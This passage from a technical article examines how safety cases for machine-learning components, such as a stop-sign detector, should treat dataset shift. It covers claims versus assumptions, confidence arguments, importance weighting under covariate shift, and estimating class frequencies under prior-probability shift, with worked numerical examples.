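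| An unclear shape at a junction is a stop sign as often as in the test | A change in P(y given x) | Labelled images from the test roads only | Labelled road images, after months | Assumption with a recorded deficit |

The fifth row shows that a condition can be monitored without the camera. The images would not reveal a new rule, but a person who follows changes in traffic law would normally learn of it before it takes effect. How a shift is treated also depends on resources. A manufacturer with a large labelling team might move the last row from assumption to monitored condition, and one without recordings from German roads would have to treat the first row as an assumption.

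### Whether conditions on the data should be claims

Kläs and colleagues take a stricter view of the conditions on the test data, which in their words "need to be modeled as claims".

A common alternative is to argue that the team has improved the data as far as is reasonably practicable. Kläs and colleagues argue that this is not enough on its own. They conclude from data-science projects and discussions with practitioners that making the remaining defects small enough to ignore would usually cost far more than is reasonable. The remaining defects therefore have to be quantified and included in the calculation.

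They do this only for wrong labels. They give no such number for representativeness, the condition that concerns dataset shift, and they leave biased and incomplete datasets to later work.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for Dstl, a British defence research agency. They state that claims asserted as true "without justification become assumptions". By that definition, a statement in a claim box with no evidence beneath it is an assumption labelled as a claim. If it were in an oval marked "A", the symbol for an assumption, a reviewer would at least know that nobody has shown it to be true.

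A condition may also remain an assumption because the support for it is in a different document. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues treat A1.1 as an assumption for this reason and expect the safety case for the whole system to provide the argument and evidence for it.

The chain of support also has to end somewhere. If recordings support the claim that the test images match conditions on the road, the argument must also claim that the recorded routes were typical, and that claim needs evidence too. Burton and Herd borrow the phrase "uncertainty escalator" for this potentially endless series.

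Kläs and colleagues also rely on assumptions, but pessimistic ones. They assume that the component fails on every input outside the ODD and that every wrong label hides a real miss. Neither is likely to be literally true, but both are acceptable without evidence because an error in them makes the component look worse than it is. Optimistic assumptions need scrutiny, including the assumption that road conditions resemble test conditions.

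Kläs and colleagues also show how to improve on an assumption. They first assume that the component never operates outside its ODD, then replace this with an estimated probability that it does, based on fleet data and expert judgement. This probability takes up part of the permitted failure rate.

Their position is sound for conditions that developers can investigate before release, the ones they apply it to. It does not extend to statements about what roads will be like next year. Calling such a statement a claim changes nothing unless the team also plans to check it.

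A safety argument can leave a statement as an assumption and still record the doubt about it. Bloomfield and colleagues record doubts as defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as road recordings with a miss rate of 1%. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, for instance if nearly all the test images come from summer. Most doubts about dataset shift are undercutting. They show that the test is a poorer guide to the road than the argument suggests, but not that the component is unsafe there.

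Practical obstacles also affect how many conditions become claims with evidence. Data scientists usually have the evidence about test data, but they are often unfamiliar with the tools that safety engineers use to write arguments. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) presents a framework that lets them produce such evidence in Python and Jupyter Notebook, which they already use, and illustrates it with an example about test data quality.

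### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, who worked out the small hazard argument described at the start, proposed another place for doubts of this kind. They divide the safety case into two arguments. The safety argument links claims, contexts and evidence, and a separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust those links. The two meet at assurance claim points, which a GSN diagram marks with small black squares. Burton and Herd summarise the three kinds of link that can carry such a point:

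- Asserted context: the context is valid. For the stop-sign component, "public streets in Germany" must be an adequate description of where the vehicle will drive.
- Asserted solution: the evidence is valid and trustworthy. The test report must come from the right version of the component and from correctly labelled images.
- Asserted inference: the reasoning from the lower claims to the upper one is appropriate.

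At each point, the confidence argument has to give reasons to think the assertion is probably true. It also has to show that the team has identified the remaining assurance deficits and that these deficits are too small to cause concern.

This gives the invariance a definite place in the diagram only if the engineers draw the argument in enough detail. If the goal "the component misses at most 0.2% of stop signs on the road" rests directly on the test report, the link to the evidence hides the step from test to road. Engineers can insert an intermediate goal, "the component misses at most 0.2% under the test distribution". The step from this goal to the one above it is then an inference with its own assurance claim point, and the engineers have to state in the confidence argument there what stays the same between test and road and why.

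The number of links given an assurance claim point varies even within one research group. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, puts one on the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence, and considers the safety case incomplete without them. In the later AMLAS pattern, the model and the data still have assurance claim points. Paterson and colleagues write that confidence arguments may also be appropriate for the top-level contexts, but they leave these out of the diagram to keep it clear. The diagram therefore has no mark to alert a reviewer to the completeness of the ODD, which they describe as an open research problem.

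Picardi and colleagues also give an example of a confidence argument about data. A component has to identify medical conditions in scans from UK hospitals. The data requirement is that the scans come from all four models of MRI machine in use there, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four, which a reviewer can easily check. If the hospitals buy a fifth model, the evidence is still accurate but no longer covers every machine in use. Picardi and colleagues treat monitoring as a separate claim at system level, so the data argument would not by itself lead anyone to notice the new machine.

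Burton and Herd apply assurance claim points to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. In analysing the evidence for a well-defined input space (G2.1), they note that nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. They suggest a simpler requirement, to detect every obstacle, human or not, along with tighter restrictions on the environment and continued observation in operation. The simpler requirement also protects against some concept shifts. If a new kind of vehicle blurs the distinction between pedestrian and rider, a component that has to detect all obstacles is unaffected because it doesn't rely on that distinction.

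The argument that the safety requirements are complete (G2.2) is weakest in its inference, because the properties the team measures, such as robustness, may not be the ones that matter for safety. Burton and Herd recommend a systematic safety analysis of the performance results.

The most instructive case is out-of-distribution detection, part of G4.3, because all three kinds of link are weak there:

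- Context: the team cannot define which inputs are out of distribution without a clear definition of which are in distribution, and G2.1 does not provide one.
- Solution: such inputs are rare, so it is hard to measure how well the detector finds them. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests with synthetic and augmented images.
- Inference: even a good detector helps only if unusual inputs cause a relevant share of the failures. Burton and Herd suggest targeted experiments to find out whether they do.

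If a detector is trained only on examples inside the operational design domain, its false alarm rate can be measured but its detection rate cannot. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the numerical argument. A monitored condition that relies on such a detector alone is therefore weak, and the assumption behind it still needs a recorded deficit.

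Burton and Herd demonstrate the method on a hypothetical function, with no measurements from a real detector. Their table of examples leaves out G3 and G6, the goals that most directly involve dataset shift. They do grade how severe each uncertainty is, which a plain list of assumptions would not show.

### Contexts and changing models in recent safety cases

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that combines camera images with instructions in ordinary language. Most of the argument concerns whether the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The paper records the operating conditions as contexts of the top goal: SimLingo runs in the CARLA driving simulator, uses a camera as its sensor, and shares the road with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

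The statement that pedestrians behave randomly is about P(x), and programmers can make it true in a simulator. On a real road, pedestrians wait for lights and follow each other across, and their behaviour changes near schools and stadiums. If someone reused the safety case for a real vehicle, this context would become an unsupported and probably false assumption, and the diagram would not distinguish it from harmless background such as the type of sensor. Step 1 of the procedure, which requires a sentence that could be false, would reveal the problem.

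Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, put more weight on observing the system in use. They write mainly about generative AI and propose connecting safety claims to live metrics so that the safety case changes as new results arrive. Many of their claims would therefore be close to monitored conditions.

They also point out that classical safety cases take for granted that the system in use is the one that was tested. This may not hold when an application runs on another company's model, as many do, because that company may update the model without the application owner's control. In the failure-rate formula, the errors m(x, y) then change along with the weights P(x, y), so the old test results would not apply even if the test data matched the operating data perfectly. Evidence gathered before release cannot show that the supplier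 will leave the model unchanged. If the supplier reports a version number with each output, the owner can monitor it and repeat the tests after a change. Without a version number or a contractual promise, the owner can only assume that the model is the one tested.

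## Arguing safety under covariate shift

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the probability of error on each input, so engineers can reuse old test results to recalculate the failure rate for the new mix. For the safety argument, they must then justify their estimate of the new mix, and the old tests are usually weaker evidence about the new failure rate than a fresh test of the same size would be.

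### Reweighting the test results

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the test and q(x) its probability on the road. The weight of a test case is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

so an input that is four times as common on the road as in the test has a weight of 4. With e(x) again standing for the probability that the component's output on x is wrong,

failure rate on the road = Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · e(x)

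The last sum is an average over the test distribution, so the testers can estimate it by adding up the weights of the test cases on which the component failed and dividing by the number of test cases. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

In an invented example, a component misses 0.001 of stop signs by day and 0.006 at night. The test images are 90% day and 10% night, but in use the vehicles meet 60% of their signs by day and 40% at night. A day image then has a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and a night image has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, so one miss at night counts as much as six by day. In 10,000 tests, the testers would expect 9 misses by day and 6 at night, which is a miss rate of 0.0015 without weights. With weights, the rate is (9 · 0.67 + 6 · 4)/10,000, or about 0.0030. The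 unweighted rate meets the target of 0.002, but the weighted rate, which estimates the miss rate on the road, does not.

All day images have the same weight here, and so do all night images. The engineers can therefore skip the individual weights and divide the ODD into cells, in this case day and night. For each cell c, they multiply its share q_c of the signs on the road by its miss rate r_c:

failure rate on the road = Σ q_c · r_c = 0.6 · 0.001 + 0.4 · 0.006 = 0.0030

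If the night share is n, the sum is 0.001 + 0.005 · n, which meets the target only while n is at most 20%. As in the delivery example, this limit on n is the monitored condition.

The operator has to calculate the night share from signs, not hours of driving, because a vehicle that spends a fifth of its driving time at night may meet more or fewer than a fifth of its signs then. The share is also an estimate, so the operator has to act when the observed share is still somewhat below the bound. If 180 of 1,000 recorded signs were at night, for example, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the true share is about 20%. Statistical tests for a changed mix, which belong to runtime monitoring, can help.

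The miss rate under any mix of day and night cannot exceed that of the worse cell. If the developers reduced the night miss rate to 0.002, the component would meet its target under every mix, and nobody would have to monitor the night share. This may cost more than a monitor, but it would remove a condition that can fail after release.

### The cost in evidence

Weighting makes some test cases count more than others, and the result then depends on fewer of them. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, compares this to an opinion poll, in which each person's vote should carry about the same weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

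effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Both sums run over the test cases. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) notes that the effective sample size lies between 1, when a single case has all the weight, and the actual number of cases, when all weights are equal. For 1,000 tests split 90/10 between two conditions that occur 60/40 in use, the weights add up to 900 · 0.67 + 100 · 4 = 1,000, and their squares to 900 · 0.44 + 100 · 16 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,000 = 500.

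This formula for effective sample size is a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 paper by Kong and argue that its derivation relies on so many approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as a rough estimate. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) cites Owen's objection that the formula uses only the weights, not the outcomes.

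Owen's objection matters for stop signs because the misses are concentrated in the cell with the fewest tests and the largest weight. The variance of the weighted miss rate is about

(0.9 · 0.44 · 0.001 + 0.1 · 16 · 0.006) / 1,000 = 0.00001

The miss rate estimated from M fresh tests at the 60/40 mix has a variance of about 0.003/M, which equals 0.00001 when M is 300. The 1,000 tests therefore estimate the miss rate about as precisely as 300 fresh ones would. The table repeats both calculations for other night shares.

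| Night share in use | Miss rate in use | Effective sample size, usual formula | Fresh tests with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0015 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.0020 | 900 | about 640 |
| 40% | 0.0030 | 500 | about 300 |
| 70% | 0.0045 | 200 | about 150 |

The bound of 20% on the night share also assumes that the two miss rates are known exactly. Suppose the team has 100,000 test images, as in the example by Kläs and colleagues, and finds 90 misses by day and 60 at night. At the example's confidence level of 0.9999, the upper limits are about 0.00145 for the day rate and 0.0094 for the night rate. With these limits, the permitted night share falls from 20% to about 7%, which is less than the share in the test. Limiting each rate separately is somewhat pessimistic, but a combined limit would not help much, because the test has 150 misses in total and Kläs and colleagues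 accept fewer than 149. With a million images and the same rates, the permitted share rises to about 15%.

Large weights have a similar effect in conformal risk control, which sets a model's decision threshold so that its expected error stays below a chosen limit. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the error term under covariate shift grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The proof assumes that the weights are known, but a manufacturer would have only estimates, a case the paper leaves for future work.

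One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* describes the trade-off: flattening reduces the variance but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. This may be useful for training an accurate model. In the stop-sign example, a power of 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 500 to about 870, but the estimated miss rate falls from 0.0030 to 0.0021. Flattening makes the component look safer than it is because night is underrepresented in the test and harder for the component. A safety case should therefore use full weights and accept the wider uncertainty.

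### Estimating the operational profile

Dong and colleagues apply the sum over cells to much smaller cells. Their method estimates the operational profile and combines it with a failure rate for each cell. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. This relies on an observation about image datasets, that images with different labels differ by at least some minimum distance.
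2. Estimate how often an input falls into each cell, using kernel density estimation, which turns recorded inputs into a smooth distribution by spreading each one over its neighbourhood. This step needs no labels.
3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell by running the model on random inputs from the cell and counting the errors.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and calculate an upper bound from their variances.

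Steps 2 and 3 contain most of the assumptions. Dong and colleagues assume that the dataset follows the operational profile, which rules out covariate shift between the dataset and operation. They admit this may not hold because developers often collect balanced data, and they suggest building a separate operational dataset from earlier products, simulation and expert knowledge. They consider this manageable because the dataset needs no labels. For stop signs, a manufacturer could use unlabelled recordings from vehicles already in service.

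The method labels a cell that has no data with the model's most frequent prediction there, assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. If the model is consistently wrong in a cell, the method treats its wrong answer as correct and the estimate omits the errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose paying people to label such cells. When recorded inputs in one cell have different labels, they pessimistically set the cell's failure rate to 1.

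They first tried the method on a challenge by Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. With 62,500 cells, the estimated failure rate was 0.0049. Weighting every cell equally gave a lower figure, 0.0030, because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where points were also most frequent. The ordinary test error was 0.0180, nearly four times the estimated failure rate. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error and the estimated failure rate measure the same quantity, and anyone using the lower one in a safety case would have to explain the difference.

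The reported 97.5% upper bound, 0.0049 after rounding, also needs checking. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives a bound of 0.0088 for the reported variance of 0.000004. The published bound is correct only if the values listed as variances are standard deviations.

Images have too many dimensions for cells to cover the whole input space, so Dong and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can rebuild the image from them. They estimate the profile in the compressed space and test only a sample of small regions around recorded images. The results for two standard datasets follow. Adversarial training means training on images slightly altered to mislead the model.

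| Dataset | Training | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the two measures even rank the models differently. The test error counts mistakes on the original photographs, while the estimate also counts mistakes on slightly altered copies, which the method treats as equally likely within each region. Dong and colleagues regard the estimate as more informative because it includes robustness to small disturbances. For a claim about the road, that is true only if such disturbances occur there about as often as the method assumes.

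The image version also seems to count the profile twice. It picks recorded images at random, so common kinds of image already come up more often, and then weights each one by how common it is. In the invented test set with 90% day images, if day and night images are equally varied, night images would make up about 1% of the total weight instead of 10%, and the estimated miss rate would fall from 0.0015 to 0.0011. If the component fails mostly on rare inputs, the estimate is too low.

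Dong and colleagues also applied the method in three case studies. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as pipes and oil barrels. The researchers compressed each of the vehicle's images from 196,608 values to 8 and found that adversarial training made the detector more reliable.

Adversarial training risked making the detector less reliable on a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. The detector's average precision, a common accuracy score, fell from 0.995 to 0.791 for stop signs and from 0.990 to 0.520 for one-way signs.

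The third study used CORONET, a decision-support tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Because CORONET has only 11 inputs, the study could compare its calculated estimate with one from 100,000 random samples, and the two agreed. This is evidence that the calculation works when there are few inputs. It doesn't test the assumed profile, because neither estimate used data on how hospitals later used the tool.

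Operational profiles matter for language models too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A simple weighted average of these scores is 87% if nine in ten tasks resemble the first set and 73% if half do. The evaluation's mixes were illustrative because nobody had measured what users ask.

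### The resulting claims and assumptions

Written out for the stop-sign component, the argument under covariate shift has these parts:

| Statement | Available support | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate in each cell is at most the stated limit | Labelled tests in that cell | Claim |
| Every cell that vehicles can meet contains enough tests | Number of tests per cell | Claim |
| The test cases are independent | Sampling plan | Claim |
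| At most 20% of signs are met at night, or fewer once the limits include statistical uncertainty | Route records before release, time stamps afterwards | Claim at release, monitored condition afterwards |
| Within a cell, images on the road follow the same distribution as in the test | Partial, from comparing features such as street lighting | Assumption with a recorded deficit |
| P(y given x) is unchanged | None for the future | Assumption with a recorded deficit |

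In GSN, the top goal concerns the miss rate on the road, and the strategy is to argue over the cells. Each cell has its own goal, supported by a test report, and another goal covers the mix of cells. The last two rows are assumptions of the strategy, because the sum over cells is wrong if either is false. Concept shift violates the last assumption and needs separate treatment.

Dong and colleagues present all their modelling assumptions as side-claims, which justify steps in the argument, and say that these must be justified for each application. Direct evidence is unlikely for several of them, such as the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, so in practice they remain assumptions.

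A camera records many nearly identical images of the same sign, so they are not independent samples. Dong and colleagues therefore count only the first frame in which an object becomes large enough to recognise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, confine each reliability claim to one "operational slice", such as a dry urban road by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with a given software version. Even within a slice, they consider independence an approximation, because each decision a vehicle makes affects the next.

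They also consider logs that record a failure but not whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. An assessor using such logs can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious. The records behind a weighted miss rate should therefore include the type of each failure and the cell in which it happened.

### Where the argument breaks down

The assumption about inputs within a cell is least plausible when the cells are coarse. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD by weather and time of day and estimates a separate success rate for each combination. In its test on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, a detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in the images. It also found 65% on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights and 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure has a very narrow uncertainty range and does not show the poor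 result in fog.

Herd and colleagues use a calculus that records uncertainty separately from the estimate, so a cell with 22 cases remains visibly uncertain. When they combined the cells, the expected overall rate was still 65%, but the recorded uncertainty was about 21 times as large. The two rates had to agree because the weights for the cells came from the same images. The experiment therefore shows how much a single average can hide, but not how well the method predicts performance under a new mix.

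Their method also lets the operator update the cells with data from the field. If the vehicle assigns an 80% probability to clear weather, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss for clear weather and 0.2 for the alternative. Wrong weather information distorts the estimates most in cells with little data. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some results from clear days into the foggy cell, even small amounts noticeably raised its estimated success rate.

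Finer cells make the assumption more plausible, but there may be too many of them to test. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define measurable bands for an automated parking system. For example, rain is moderate from 0.25 cm per hour and heavy from 0.77, and fog has five levels of visibility. Their bands for vehicle lighting, surrounding light, rain, fog, snow and speed can produce up to 2 · 5 · 3 · 5 · 3 · 3 = 1,350 combinations. To show a miss rate of at most 0.002 at a confidence level of 0.9999, a single cell needs about 4,600 tests without a miss, so all the combinations together would need more than six million. Only the weighted sum has to meet the target, but most rare cells would have hardly any tests.

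If a cell has no tests, p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Hodge and colleagues list heavier rain or fog than the developers expected among the causes of covariate shift, and weighting cannot correct for it if nobody tested in such weather. The only safe assumption for an untested cell is a miss rate of 1. If 1% of signs appear in untested fog, this adds 0.01 to the overall miss rate, which is five times the target. The team then has to collect images in fog or exclude fog from the ODD, and excluding it leaves the problem of handling inputs from outside the ODD.

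Engineers could avoid choosing cells by estimating a weight for each image from its pixels, but in practice the estimates are often poor. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), a few test cases with very large weights can dominate the result, and the effective sample size collapses. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) adds that much of the existing theory assumes that the weights are either bounded or known exactly. Neither assumption is safe for camera images from an open road.

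*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the weights in a low-dimensional space of learned features and finds two opposite mistakes. If the weights leave out a change that affects the component's errors, the result is biased. If they correct for a change that doesn't, such as a new colour of road surface that the component handles equally well, they add uncertainty without any benefit. The first mistake is more serious for a safety case, and engineers would have to argue that the learned features include everything that makes a sign hard to see.

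*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) chooses weights that match a few summary figures from deployment, such as the share of each category, instead of estimating the full ratio. A team could match the share of signs seen at night and the share seen in rain. This method is more stable and easier to review, but it does not determine how often night and rain coincide. If 40% of signs appear at night and 20% in rain, rainy nights could account for anywhere from 0 to 20% of signs. Suppose the component misses 2% of signs on rainy nights, 0.6% on dry nights and 0.1% by day in any weather. The overall miss rate could then be anywhere from 0.30% to 0.58%, even though both shares match the road exactly.

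## Arguing safety under prior-probability shift

Prior-probability shift leaves the error rate within each class unchanged, so engineers can reuse their old test results without weighting them, as long as each claim in the safety case is about a single class. Many natural wordings of the claim mix the classes, and a claim worded that way can become false even if the component doesn't change.

### Which claims survive

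The stop-sign target still holds after the shift because it limits misses per sign shown. Missed signs per mile increase with the number of signs, so a limit on that figure may no longer hold.

Safety engineers already separate these two quantities. As Kläs and colleagues explain, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 sets a target failure probability for a function that acts on demand, such as a manual emergency shutdown, and a target failure rate for one that acts continuously, such as collision avoidance. Each stop sign is a demand in this sense, and the link between the two is a multiplication:

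missed signs per 1,000 miles = signs per 1,000 miles × miss rate per sign

Prior-probability shift affects only the number of signs. If the makers accept one missed sign per 1,000 miles (an invented figure) and the miss rate is at most 0.002, the vehicle can pass up to 500 signs in that distance.

Safety claims stated per input or per alarm depend on the class mix less obviously. Suppose a hazard detector has a sensitivity of 0.99, so it reports 99% of hazards, and a specificity of 0.95, so it stays silent on 95% of harmless inputs. Its safety case allows at most 0.002 missed hazards per input. If a share p of inputs are hazards, the detector misses 0.01 · p hazards per input, so it meets the limit only while p is at most 20%. A test set with 10% hazards would give a rate of 0.001, well within the limit, and the test report would not show that this result depends on p.

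| Share of hazards | Missed hazards per 1,000 inputs | False alarms per 1,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are true | Share of silent outputs that hide a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 49.5 | 17% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1 | 45 | 69% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 2 | 40 | 83% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 95% | 1.0% |

When the share of hazards falls from 10% to 1%, the share of alarms that are true falls from 69% to 17%, although the detector treats every input as before. The detector misses fewer hazards in total, but a person who checks each alarm now finds that five out of six are false, and may start to dismiss alarms. The detector and the person together would then miss a larger share of hazards, even though the detector's own miss rate has not changed. A safety case that relies on a human response therefore needs a separate claim about how many alarms are false.

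Some per-input claims are robust to prior-probability shift, such as the limit that Paterson and colleagues set for false detections, 1% of frames. The false-detection rate per frame can never exceed the false-alarm rate on frames without a sign, and nearly all frames already have no sign, so a change in the number of signs hardly affects it. The limit of 0.002 missed hazards per input would also hold for any proportion of hazards if the detector missed only 0.2% of them.

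An average can also hide a class that fails badly. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. In one experiment, they set one threshold for all classes using clip art of 65 kinds of object, then applied it to photographs. They aimed for sets that contained the right label 90% of the time. The sets did so 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst class. If that class grew to a fifth of all inputs and the other classes stayed at about 98%, the overall figure would drop to roughly 82%.

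Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage to 86.4%, but it also increased the average prediction set from 1.6 to 3.3 labels. Photographs look different from clip art, so this was not a pure prior-probability shift and the thresholds had no coverage guarantee. In a controlled test with pure prior-probability shift, Han and colleagues found that separate thresholds kept every class close to the target. In a third experiment, on two collections of recorded human actions, the worst class was almost never covered with either common or separate thresholds. A per-class coverage claim still holds when only the class frequencies change, but not necessarily under other shifts.

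The argument also needs enough evidence for each class, which takes a lot of labelling when a class is rare. If 1% of road images show a stop sign, testers who pick images at random must label about ten million to find the 100,000 signs in the test by Kläs and colleagues. They can avoid most of this labelling by searching for signs, for example with a map, but then they must take care not to favour signs that are easy to see.

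### Correcting scores for a new class frequency

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 that is meant to be the probability of a class given the input. Under prior-probability shift, that probability changes. If the scores were right before the shift and the new class frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem gives the new ones:

P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) · r(y) / Σ P_old(y'|x) · r(y'), where r(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

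The sum runs over all classes y'. Suppose the share of hazards falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The ratio r is then 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for hazards and 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 for harmless inputs. An input with a score of 0.5 gets a new score of

0.5 · 0.1 / (0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 1.1) = 0.05 / 0.6 ≈ 0.083

The image contains the same evidence for a hazard, but hazards are now much less common.

The correction can be dangerous in a safety case if the developers leave the alarm threshold unchanged. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.5 or more. After the correction, an input needs an old score of about 0.917 to reach 0.5. If 1% of the hazards in the test scored below 0.5 and another 6% scored between 0.5 and 0.917, the miss rate rises from 1% to 7%. The detector would make fewer errors overall, because it would avoid many false alarms, but the claim about missed hazards would be false. The correction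 here changes the component's errors m(x, y), which the safety argument treats as fixed.

Prior-probability shift does not change the distribution of scores within each class, so developers can estimate the miss rate at any new threshold from the fraction of hazards in the old tests that score below it. A safety case can allow corrected scores as long as it specifies the threshold by its miss rate rather than by a score value.

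Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, propose corrections that do not assume a particular type of shift and that change all the scores so that the average score for each class equals its known frequency. In one example, a hospital system learns to distinguish subtypes of a disease in country A and then moves to country B, where records include how common each subtype is but none of the measurements the model needs. They prove that a suitable correction reduces a chosen measure of average error if the frequencies are exact, and their experiments show that it often still helps if they are approximate. The proof does not support a per-class claim, because the average error over all inputs can improve while the miss rate gets worse, as in the example above.

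### Estimating class frequencies without labels

Both the correction and any claim per input or per alarm require the new class frequencies. Counting how often the component reports each class is a poor way to estimate them. For example, at a hazard share of 1%, the hypothetical detector raises an alarm on 0.99 · 0.01 + 0.05 · 0.99 = 5.94% of inputs, nearly six times the true share.

As in the red-patch example, the fixed error rates make it possible to calculate the true share:

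p = (share of alarms − 0.05) / (0.99 − 0.05) = (0.0594 − 0.05) / 0.94 = 0.01

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes and call it Black Box Shift Estimation. Epidemiologists had used the same idea for screening tests since the 1960s, as they acknowledge. The method has three steps:

1. On labelled data from before the shift, measure the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier reports class i when the true class is j.
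2. On unlabelled data from after the shift, count how often the classifier reports each class.
3. Find the class frequencies that, multiplied by the matrix, give those counts. Mathematically, this means inverting the matrix.

The method uses only the classifier's error rates, so it works even if the classifier is biased and its scores are badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the need for the method with an imagined clinic. A model learns to recognise pneumonia from X-rays when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months it flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real share is higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model finds half of all pneumonia cases and gives a false alarm for 0.05% of healthy patients. Before the winter, its misses and false alarms cancel out, so its count is right by luck. In January,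 the real share is (0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005), or about 9.9%, almost twice the share the model flags.

The estimate depends on three assumptions, which Lipton and colleagues state: P(x|y) has not changed, every class that occurs in use also occurred in the labelled data, and the confusion matrix can be inverted. Developers can check the third assumption before release. It fails if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart, and the estimate is poor if the classifier can barely do so. With two classes, the formula divides by sensitivity minus false-alarm rate. If these are 0.30 and 0.25, any error in the share of alarms becomes 20 times as large in the estimate. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also warns that inverting the matrix may amplify slight errors in it.

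The share of a rare class is hard to estimate even with a good detector. If the testers measured the false-alarm rate of 5% on 1,000 harmless images, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and this error carries over almost fully to the estimated hazard share. That matters little if the safety case only needs to show that hazards stay below 20%, but it makes a share of 1% nearly impossible to distinguish from one of 2%. A change in the appearance of harmless images can distort the estimate in the same way. If a new kind of advertising board raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the estimate doubles from 1% to about 2% while the true share stays the same.

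### How the estimates perform

González and colleagues tested six methods for estimating the share of positive reviews in samples of 500 Amazon product reviews, after training on 5,000 labelled reviews. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the methods. The iterative method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, corrects every score with the Bayes formula, averages the corrected scores to get new class frequencies, and repeats both steps until the frequencies converge.

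| Share of positive reviews in the sample, compared with training | Counting the reports | Correcting with the confusion matrix | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 points higher | 16.7 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| 80 points higher | 35.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

The matrix correction sometimes failed badly, mostly when only 2% of the training reviews belonged to one of the classes. In nearly half of its 100 worst cases, the denominator in the formula was below 0.05. Safety engineers are likely to meet this problem because hazards are often rare in their data. Regularised versions of the method limit such errors by penalising estimates far from the old class frequencies, according to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). This makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the old frequencies, so it tends to understate hazards that have become more common.

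The iterative method is a form of maximum likelihood that treats the model's scores as true probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* notes that it does worse than the matrix method when applied naively, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends recalibrating the scores first.

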